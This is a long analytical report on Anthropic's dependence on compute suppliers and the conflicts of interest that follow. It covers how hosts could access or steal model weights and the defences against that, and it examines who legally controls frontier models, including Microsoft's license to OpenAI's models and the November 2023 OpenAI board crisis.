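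That protection lasts only as long as Amazon keeps the shares. Most of the suppliers' shares are non-voting, but they generally become ordinary voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A public listing makes it easier for a supplier to sell shares.

Google's incentives are less clear. Gemini competes directly with Claude, and Google needs TPUs for both. A modest delay in Anthropic's capacity might barely reduce the value of Google's Anthropic shares while helping Gemini in an important month. But Google would lose rent on the machines it did not deliver, and other customers would hear about the delay.

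Suppliers without a competing model do not face this conflict. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, which runs a worldwide network for delivering websites. The contract amounts to 39% of Akamai's revenue, so Akamai has a strong reason to keep Anthropic satisfied. But a supplier that depends this heavily on one customer is also more likely to fail if that customer does.

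### Money that arrives with conditions

Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic money for later years, and the conditions, which Zinner describes, give them some influence over when Anthropic receives it.

In March 2026 Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares, which usually rank ahead of common shares if a company fails. It also agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. That money depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. Google can postpone the part tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them, though Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them. Anthropic had not used any of the $20 billion by June 30.

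Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of non-voting shares at the public offering price, and any purchase would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount. Anthropic reported no such purchase in the prospectus it filed before setting a price range, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). The option let Google choose between owning more of Anthropic immediately and supporting it later.

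Amazon signed its agreement in April. It bought about $5.0 billion of the same preferred shares and promised up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity under their commercial agreements. Amazon receives shares for this money up to its ownership limit, and anything above the limit stays an interest-free loan.

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
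| Shares bought in spring 2026 | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Further money promised | Up to $20 billion | Up to $15 billion |
| What releases it | Conditions in third-party compute agreements; revenue targets | Compute-capacity milestones, $5 billion at a time |
| Average minimum payment for its cloud | $16.5 billion a year | $11.0 billion a year |
| How long the promised money would cover that minimum | About 15 months | About 16 months |

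Money that arrives together with new machines helps Anthropic pay for them. Broadcom's notes similarly help it pay chip rent, though Broadcom has no competing model. But Google's revenue targets could let it withhold money when Anthropic needs it most. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, its minimum payments over the next 12 months would exceed its revenue, and Google might then be free to delay the money. A bank would also delay, but unlike a bank, Google competes for Anthropic's customers with Gemini.

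Amazon's milestones could also reward Anthropic for taking more capacity from Amazon rather than from a cheaper supplier. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out the number of capacity units in the published contracts, along with Google's revenue targets, so it is unclear how strong this incentive is. It is also unclear whether Amazon could delay its own payment by delivering machines late.

Amazon has another advantage from an older arrangement. It holds $6.2 billion of interest-free loans to Anthropic that would have become shares if Amazon had not reached its ownership limit. When the loans fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to subtract them from money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If Anthropic were in trouble, Amazon could recover part of its loans this way while other lenders waited.

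### A rival that can leave in 90 days

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month for computing, or nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion.

SpaceX and Anthropic have stressed different features of the deal. In June, SpaceX cited the right to leave on 90 days' notice as its reason for not publishing the agreements (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). In October, Anthropic disclosed the fixed terms that rule out any notice before 2027.

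From early 2027, the notice period is much shorter than the time Anthropic needs to replace the machines. If SpaceXAI gave notice in January 2027, Anthropic could lose the first block of compute in April. Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so replacements ordered that January would arrive between January and July 2028. It would have to fill a gap of 9 to 15 months at short-notice prices, or serve fewer customers.

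SpaceXAI would lose a lot of money by ending Anthropic's rental unless another lab was ready to take over. If half of the roughly $37 billion in rent it expects each year is profit, which is only a guess, and Grok makes 60 cents of profit per dollar of sales, Grok would need about $31 billion in new annual sales to replace that profit. That is nearly half of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's pace. If another lab would pay 90% of Anthropic's rent, SpaceXAI would lose only $3.7 billion a year by switching, and Grok would need just over $6 billion in new sales.

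SpaceXAI may also want the machines back for its own use. It trains Grok on the same campus, and if it falls behind other labs, a hundred thousand chips may be worth far more to it than the rent. Taking them back would harm Anthropic as much as a hostile decision would, and SpaceXAI could truthfully say it needed them.

Jing raises the opposite concern, that SpaceXAI might compete less hard. If Grok takes a customer from Claude, Anthropic needs less compute and may rent less from SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI earns 63% of its revenue from Anthropic, so it has reason to avoid a price war. If it did, customers would pay more for both models, although Anthropic would benefit.

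### Signs that suppliers favor themselves or their partners

In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company had given scarce new GPUs first to its own products, such as Copilot, and to its research teams. She estimated that Azure would have grown by more than 40% in the quarter if cloud customers had received all of the new chips. This is the kind of choice Anthropic's warning describes, although Microsoft's contracts probably allowed it and Hood did not say that any lab received less than it had ordered.

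Labs have themselves refused to supply competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Windsurf makes a coding tool, and OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute. A cloud company that wanted to stop serving Anthropic could give the same reasons.

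Nvidia is in a slightly different position because its main business is selling chips to all the labs. It has invested in OpenAI, xAI and CoreWeave, and Jing worries that it could favor them when chips are scarce, although no public evidence suggests that it has. Jing also argues that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to favor them, but this goes too far because doing so could damage its relations with every other customer. A small stake could still matter when two labs offer the same price for the same chips, since Nvidia loses nothing by choosing the one it partly owns.

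Outsiders can hardly tell whether a supplier is short of machines or holding them back, because the customer sees a late delivery either way. Misuse of a customer's information is even harder to detect. A supplier that releases a cheaper product just before a customer's launch may have learned of the launch from its cloud division, or may have guessed. The customer's best protection is therefore a contract that lets it inspect the supplier's records and requires the supplier to keep its cloud staff apart from its model developers.

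### What competition authorities have decided

The FTC published a staff report in January 2025 on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Its staff used the agency's power to demand documents and found that the labs had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services. They also warned that such deals could make it harder for the labs to change suppliers, and could give the investors sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lack. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

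In Jing's reading, the investors were in effect tying their money to the purchase of their own cloud services. A smaller cloud company may offer equally good machines at the same price and still lose the contract because it can't invest billions in the lab. Amazon's interest-free loans suggest how large this advantage is. At the 9% that Broadcom charges, interest on $6.2 billion would be about $560 million a year. To match that, a competitor without money to lend would have to charge about 5% less than Amazon on an $11 billion contract. This comparison overstates Amazon's advantage, because Anthropic also gives up shares in return for such loans.

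Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the same partnerships counted as mergers. It asked whether the investor had gained at least "material influence" over the lab's policy and whether the deal was large enough in Britain for the CMA to review.

| Partnership | CMA decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024: no review | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' market share were too small |
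| Google and Anthropic | November 2024: no review | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025: no review | Microsoft had material influence from 2019 and had not since gained control |

The decision on Amazon might be different today. It depended partly on Anthropic earning no more than £70 million a year in Britain, and Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

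None of these decisions addressed whether a supplier could misuse its position, because merger law is about who has gained influence over a company. SpaceXAI can end its contract with Anthropic without owning any Anthropic shares, so a merger review would probably miss this risk. The American government has sometimes used merger cases to protect buyers of a shared input. In a 2001 case that Riordan describes, the Department of Justice allowed the door maker Premdor to merge with Masonite on condition that Masonite sold one of its plants to a new competitor. But the government could impose that condition only because the two companies needed approval to merge.

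A lab that lost its supply could instead sue under American monopoly law. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains and ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court was much more skeptical of forcing companies to deal with competitors, partly because judges would have to set the price. Jing concludes that a company that sues now has to show that the supplier gave up profitable business and that only a wish to harm competitors can explain why.

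A lab would find this hard to prove during a shortage, because a supplier that moved the machines to its own model or to a higher-paying customer would have an ordinary business reason. The lab would also have to show that the supplier is a monopolist, and none of the four suppliers that compete with Anthropic controls the market for AI compute alone.

Enforcement continued in 2026 without settling the question. In February, news reports said the FTC was questioning Microsoft's competitors as part of an inquiry into the company's cloud and AI business. In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, one of the restrictions that had worried critics of the partnership. According to Jing, OpenAI had threatened antitrust action over its cloud spending requirements. The threat may have helped OpenAI in the negotiations, even though no court ruled on it.

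## Can the owner of the data center read or copy the model?

A supplier can learn a lab's plans from its orders, but it would need the model weights to copy the lab's model. Even the weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a single storage drive. A host that took them would be stealing them, unless a license allowed it to have a copy. How easily a host could take the weights depends on where they are readable and who has access to those places.

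### Where the weights are and who can reach them

A lab keeps a model's weights on storage drives in the data center, both as finished models and as backups saved during training. The weights cross the network when a machine loads the model, and they stay in the memory of the processors and accelerators while it runs. A lab can encrypt the weights on drives and on the network, but they are normally readable in memory because chips calculate with unencrypted numbers.

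According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the software that can read a running model's memory includes the operating system, the cloud provider's administrative tools and the hypervisor, the program that lets several customers share one machine. A provider's administrator, or a hacker using the administrator's account, might therefore copy a running model even if the lab has encrypted every drive.

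According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, labs sometimes still keep model weights outside the data center, on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common.

| Who might reach the weights | Cloud rental | Direct lease | Full ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's administrators | Yes, through the software underneath the lab's own | Usually not, if the lab runs the machines itself | There is no outside host |
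| Repair and site staff | The provider's employees and contractors | The site operator's staff and visiting technicians | The lab's own staff and contractors |
| Makers of chips and servers | Yes, through built-in software | Yes | Yes |
| The lab's employees | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under a direct lease, the lab can run its software on "bare-metal" machines, with no provider's software underneath. None of the companies behind the Lake Mariner site needs an account on Anthropic's machines, but somebody still has to open them to replace failed parts. A lab that owned the site could choose and vet that person itself, though it would still depend on chip makers, whose built-in software it can't fully inspect.

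### Encryption and who holds the key

Encryption makes the weights unreadable without the key, so someone who steals an encrypted drive or taps an encrypted cable gets nothing useful. But cloud providers often hold their customers' keys, and encryption then offers little protection from the provider.

A lab can instead hold the key and release it only to machines it approves. The provider then can't read the stored file on its own, and the lab has a record of every machine that received the key. However, an approved machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If the provider's administrators control that machine, the lab's key protects only the stored copy.

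Labs therefore add other controls. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists approval by a second employee before anyone gets access to weights, hourly logins for the most powerful accounts, and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Someone with a fast connection could copy a two-terabyte, trillion-parameter model in minutes. If the lab held unapproved traffic to 10 megabits per second, the copy would take about 18 days, which would give security staff time to notice. These limits work well against a remote hacker but less well against a host that controls the network equipment.

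### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The processor sets up a virtual machine, a separate computer created in software, and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The host's administrators can switch the virtual machine off, but they see only scrambled data if they look at its memory. The accelerator receives the weights over an encrypted link and blocks the host from reading its memory.

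The lab also needs to know that nobody has tampered with the software. The chips compute a fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a key the manufacturer built in, a step called attestation. A server the lab trusts checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version the lab approved. It releases the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass, as NVIDIA describes. If an administrator had changed the software so that it saved a copy of the model, the fingerprint would be different and the weights would stay encrypted.

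Not every accelerator has built-in protection for a model's weights. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, described two designs in 2025. In one, the accelerator has this protection. In the other, a protected processor handles the weights and passes them to an ordinary accelerator, so the lab has to secure the accelerator and the connection in some other way. A lab that uses four families of chips has to solve this problem for each of them.

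Nvidia's GPUs have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the Rubin generation extends it to a whole rack. Confidential computing is still hard to use. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had trouble checking attestations and 75% reported a shortage of skills.

Attestation also requires the lab to trust the chip maker instead of the host. This works well when the two are different companies. If Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, Nvidia vouches for the machine, and Nvidia has little reason to help Microsoft steal Claude. In Google's cloud, Google designs the TPU, runs the building and sells Gemini, so Google's signature protects the lab less well against Google. Amazon is in the same position with Trainium. Anthropic's leased TPU racks fall in between, because Google designed the chips but other companies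 run the sites.

### What confidential computing leaves exposed

According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, people who run the host, storage, network or data center should not be able to see the weights through normal control of the platform. NVIDIA acknowledges that this protection does not cover physical attacks or side channels, which are indirect clues that a chip gives off as it works. The protection also does not help if the lab's own software has a flaw or if someone corrupts the administrator who releases the keys. The host can still turn the machines off.

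In 2025, academic teams showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the memory protection of current Intel and AMD server processors. Both companies consider such attacks outside the scope of that protection. The finding is especially important for a lab that runs its model in someone else's data center, because the host is the one party that always has physical access.

Outsiders also find Nvidia's protection hard to check. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, point out that it relies on proprietary components and undocumented functions. They had to study how it works before they could look for weaknesses or test Nvidia's claims.

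Confidential computing therefore protects best against a dishonest administrator working alone and remotely. If a host's executives wanted the weights, they could give a skilled team a machine, a private room and plenty of time, and today's chips can't be relied on to stop that team.

### RAND's five levels and what the labs promise

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 ways to steal weights. It also defined five security levels (SL), each describing the attackers a system could probably stop. Most later work uses these levels.

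| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the lab is their top priority |

Since May 2025, Anthropic has applied ASL-3, a set of protections from its own security scale, to its strongest models. The protections are meant to stop most attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies, but not state programs that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic says defending against these attackers would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

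Since November 2025, people have disputed whether a host's staff count as insiders. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had promised to resist corporate spies and so had to resist those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft too. He reasoned that these companies run Claude in many ordinary data centers, where a team with an executive's backing could get almost unlimited physical access. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's main safety policy.

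Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, replied that ASL-3 protections apply in its cloud environments too. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, said the policy did not cover the threat Habryka described. In May 2025, Anthropic had changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, defined as those with access to systems that process weights. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

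Habryka answered that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, perhaps 50 to 100 people with that kind of access. If the word included staff at the cloud companies, he estimated the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people. Karnofsky had been thinking only of people with permission to handle the weights, and doubted there were thousands of them at Anthropic's partners. He also thought people who could only log in to the same machines would have difficulty taking the weights.

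Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the definition in its February 2026 report is still unclear about whose employees count. The safest reading is that Anthropic promises to protect the weights from a host's ordinary staff but has made no clear promise to protect them from a host whose leadership wants them.

Google runs Gemini mainly in its own data centers, so it seldom has to protect the model from another company that owns the building. Its 2025 safety framework recommends roughly SL2 protection for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Google has not published an audit showing which level it has reached. When it installs Gemini on machines in a customer's building, where the customer is the host, it relies on Nvidia's confidential computing to protect the weights.

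OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires a "High" standard of security for models that could, for example, help people make biological weapons. OpenAI has treated some of its leading models as part of this group since July 2025. It describes the required controls in general terms, such as layered defenses and limited access, so outsiders can't easily judge whether they would stop a data center owner's staff from reading or copying a model.

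### Would a host try?

There is no publicly known case of a company stealing the weights of a frontier model it hosts. This is only modest reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the lab might never notice. A better reason to think a host is unlikely to steal weights is that it has a lot to lose.

Habryka put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would find it worthwhile to try stealing the weights within a year at about 6%, and the chance that at least one of them had a team capable of it at about 50%. To show how theft could pay, he imagined that 30% of Microsoft's value depended on having the best model and that stolen weights raised its chance of having it by ten percentage points. The theft would then add 3% to Microsoft's expected value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, it would pay unless exposure cost the company more than 30% of its value. With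 a 30% chance, a loss of 10% would be enough to deter it.

The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that this would be a felony that could send executives to prison, so they would not treat it as a business calculation. Habryka pointed to Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests with less to gain. But unlike Volkswagen, a cloud company relies on customers trusting it with their secrets, and stealing from one would frighten all the others. Amazon would also reduce the value of its own stake in Anthropic. Theft ordered by a host's executives therefore seems unlikely, and a corrupt technician or a foreign spy on the host's staff is the more realistic danger.

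### Data centers built to keep out states

A state agency could get access to a model's weights through the cloud company that hosts it or through the lab. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a 2025 report that found neither existing data centers nor the labs secure enough to stop such an agency. The report also warned that American data centers depend on Chinese parts, such as transformers. A lab that owns its data center buys many of the same parts as a cloud company.

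Standards for more secure sites are at an early stage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that frontier data centers are a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold so much value in one place. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published a draft analysis of threats to AI data centers, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as a response to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security sites. The program of a NIST workshop that month (NIST 2026) also included a RAND standard for SL3 and a proposed overlay, or set of additional requirements, for SL5.

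The SL5 work comes from a task force of more than 50 participants, including people from AI labs, data center operators and chip suppliers (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft of the standard. The aim is a data center that could plausibly withstand the strongest state agencies even when breaking in is their top priority.

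RAND researchers think companies could now build an SL5 data center that only runs finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes dividing the site into zones joined by data diodes, devices that let data travel in one direction only, and using mathematical proof to check the most important components. Because the site would have limited outside connections, software that rarely changes and strict limits on who can enter, the researchers recommend it for national security, emergency response and trials.

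These limits would hinder research the most, where engineers change their code all day. This matters because Anthropic spends most of its compute budget on research and development, and a lab's most valuable weights are often those it has not yet released. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of a highly secure research environment, mainly to measure how much such security would slow people down, but it had not added matching physical security. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon.

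### Owning compared with a hyperscaler's security

A lab that owns its data center, or leases the whole of it, no longer has to trust a cloud company's administrators. It can also design the site to protect the model, for example by putting the machines that hold weights in a separate hall, admitting fewer people, or building RAND's one-way connections into the network from the start. A lab with a direct lease can get most of these protections if it controls the machines and writes its requirements into the contract before construction.

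A hyperscaler has spent decades defending data centers. Google and Amazon design their own security chips for their servers, and Amazon runs separate clouds for American secret and top-secret work. Anthropic offers Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, in both. A lab that opens its first site has to hire guards, check technicians and write procedures, all of which Amazon has already done. A neocloud may have almost as little experience as the lab. Anthropic added goals for physical security and for the security of its own machines in October 2026, as its data center construction and bare-metal use grew. It hopes to complete most of its list of security improvements by July 2027, but the first site of its direct program had already opened in 2026.

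New sites also increase the number of places that hold the weights. Suppose a hyperscaler's site has a 0.1% chance of leaking them each year and a new site run by the lab has a 0.5% chance. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes leaks at different sites are independent. A lab with copies at 30 hyperscaler sites then has about a 3% chance of a leak each year. If it adds five sites of its own, the risk rises to 5.4%. If it moves everything to those five sites, the risk falls to 2.5%.

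Anthropic can't easily take its models off the clouds, because cloud marketplaces bring in about half of its revenue. Its own data centers will therefore reduce the risk mainly for models it keeps off the clouds, such as those still in training. Keeping those models in a few well-guarded data centers would probably improve security more than owning the data centers would.

### Insiders and software flaws

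Much of the risk that someone will steal a model doesn't depend on who owns the data center. Anthropic groups the threats to its weights into six categories: attacks on employees' devices, attacks through suppliers, physical attacks, break-ins to cloud systems, misuse of administrator rights, and smuggling data out. Ownership most affects the risk of physical attacks and break-ins to cloud systems. It does little about a stolen laptop or a flaw in software that the lab would run anywhere. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how the risk divides among the six categories, so counting them gives only a rough idea of how much ownership matters.

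The known leaks and thefts appear to have come from people with authorized access. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, after Meta shared it with researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models. Google owns its data centers, but prosecutors charged one of its engineers in 2024 with stealing confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputing centers, and a jury convicted the engineer in January 2026.

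The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a smaller incident in 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a software flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The flaw stayed open for several weeks until an outsider reported it in April, and Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors could use the models but did not get the weights. Owning every data center would not have stopped them, because they got in through a software flaw.

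Flaws of this kind may become easier to exploit. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to make attackers with less funding more dangerous. A lab may then need a higher level of security to stop the same criminals, wherever its machines are.

Weights are also easier to guard than the knowledge of how to train them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways this knowledge could leak, some of which need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A competitor with enough compute could use a stolen training method to build its own model without entering the data center.

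## Who can decide what happens to a frontier model?

Control of a frontier model includes at least five powers: to train it, change it, release it, stop it, and use a copy of it. Almost everyone who holds one of these powers has a legal basis for it, such as votes, a license, a contract or government authority, though a thief can also run a stolen model. The table shows who usually holds each power when a lab rents its machines.

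| Power | Who usually holds it | By what right | Who else can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new model | The lab's executives | The lab employs the researchers, owns the code and has contracts for the machines | Hosts and lenders, by delivering late |
| Change a model | The lab, and any licensee with its own copy | Ownership of the weights, or a license | Large customers, through contract terms |
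| Release a model | The lab's chief executive | Company law and the lab's safety policy | Directors, governments, and licensees with a right to sell it |
| Stop a model | The lab, for every copy it controls | Ownership of the weights | Each host at its own sites; governments |
| Use a copy | The lab and its licensees | Ownership of the weights, or a license | Everyone, if the lab publishes the weights |

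Owning the machines gives a host only the power to switch them off, and its contract limits when it may do that. Hosting Claude in its data centers does not give Amazon the right to retrain it. Anthropic also has several hosts, so any one of them could reduce Anthropic's capacity but could not end the service.

### Votes at Anthropic

When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google held 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither company's shares carry voting rights.

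Amazon has 1.94 billion Anthropic shares, or 14.6% of about 13.3 billion. That looks like more than its 12% cap allows, and Amazon did not waive the cap. The cap is probably measured against a larger number of shares. A valuation of $1.5 trillion at $83 a share implies about 18 billion, presumably including shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, and Amazon has about 11% of that total. The caps do little to protect Anthropic because the investors can lift them. They may instead help Amazon and Google stay below the size at which regulators or accountants would treat them as having influence.

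If Amazon converted all of its loans to Anthropic into shares, it would own 23.6% of the company but have no vote. Lichtenberg (2026) describes Anthropic's five classes of shares in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% of general votes |
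| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | One share, held by a company of the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors |

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to elect one of five directors at first and a majority later, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust chooses directors, and those directors oversee the executives, who decide what happens to Claude. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority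 over daily management or strategy.

An empty seat can also remove the trust's majority. In early October 2026, the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of the four was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

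The founders' share decides almost everything else that goes to a shareholder vote, including the remaining directors. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once the company has had fewer than three of its founders for 90 days. Rijo also found two agreements in the filing that let Amodei vote shares held by two charities.

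Nobody could get around this by buying Amazon's stake. The shares would gain votes when sold, but the buyer would hold only part of the 49.9% of votes. The buyer would gain influence if the founders' votes disappeared, much as GM gained control of Fisher Body's board only when a voting trust expired. Even then, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would elect most directors.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. A month earlier, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the employee shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Outside investors have much less power to defend the trust. To enforce its terms in court, an investor must hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends (Sharma, 2026,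 *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). At $83 a share, that would probably cost tens of billions of dollars.

Amazon and Google have little formal say over Claude through their shares in Anthropic. They have more influence through their contracts for machines, funding and sales, and they would keep that influence even if they sold every share.

### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models

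Microsoft has a stronger claim on OpenAI's models than Amazon or Google is known to have on Claude, because it has a license to them. The agreement that OpenAI announced in October 2025 lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Microsoft's rights cover the weights, the architecture, and the code for running a model and fine-tuning it (training a finished model further to change how it behaves).

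If OpenAI withdrew a model for safety reasons, Microsoft might still be able to run it and change it. The companies have not published the full contract, which may prevent this. The announcement mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" for the most advanced models but does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

Microsoft also has temporary rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. According to the announcement, this includes models that OpenAI keeps for research or internal use, so Microsoft may have a claim even on a model that OpenAI has decided not to release.

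Microsoft's license originally covered only technology from before OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when that had happened. The board could in principle have kept later models from Microsoft by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies removed most of that power in two steps.

| Question | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
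|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has built AGI? | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | The announcement does not mention AGI |
| How long does the license to models and products last? | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| How long do the rights to research methods last? | Until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever comes first | The announcement does not mention them |
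| How long does OpenAI share revenue with Microsoft? | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, whatever OpenAI builds, up to a cap |

As late as February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. In April, Microsoft described the payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. That is true of the payments, and Microsoft's license to the models had already stopped depending on AGI in October 2025. The clause may still limit Microsoft's rights to research methods, because the April announcement did not mention them.

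OpenAI gave up little when it lost the AGI clause, which would have been hard to use because declaring AGI would have started a dispute with Microsoft, the supplier of most of its computing. But the clause was also the nonprofit board's only direct way to stop Microsoft from getting a very powerful model, and no board decision can now do that before 2032.

Microsoft would keep its license to OpenAI's models even if OpenAI moved every machine it uses into its own buildings. A lab that wants sole control should therefore worry more about giving its host a license than about renting the host's machines. Anthropic had a safeguard before its share sale, because it had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to loops. The directors elected by the trust could then have objected.

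OpenAI can also choose to give up control of some models. The October agreement allows it to publish their weights, and it cannot take back the copies people download.

### What decided the OpenAI crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, and reinstated him five days later. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it owned most of the machines OpenAI used and had a license to the company's models.

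In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described how the company responded to Altman's dismissal. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, the co-founder Greg Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Courthouse News reports that Nadella feared a mass departure and wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or starting their own company.

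By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). In the letter, quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), the employees claimed that Microsoft had promised every one of them a job. Three directors were still refusing to resign that night.

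Fortune (2026) attributes the board's reversal to the employees' threat to leave, while Piedmont Exedra (2026) notes that it came after Microsoft offered to hire everyone. The threat was necessary, since Microsoft's offer would have had little effect if employees had wanted to stay. A board that can replace one executive in a week can't replace 97% of its staff. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

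Like Microsoft, the business software company Salesforce was trying to hire them, Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. Salesforce had no right to OpenAI's models, whereas at Microsoft they could have continued working on the same models with the same kind of machines. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power it needed if OpenAI disappeared.

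The best evidence on how much Microsoft's offer mattered comes from Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", according to California Insider. She had a reason to stress outside pressure, since the board's decision had failed. But her account fits the order of events, because the employees relied on Microsoft's promise in their letter.

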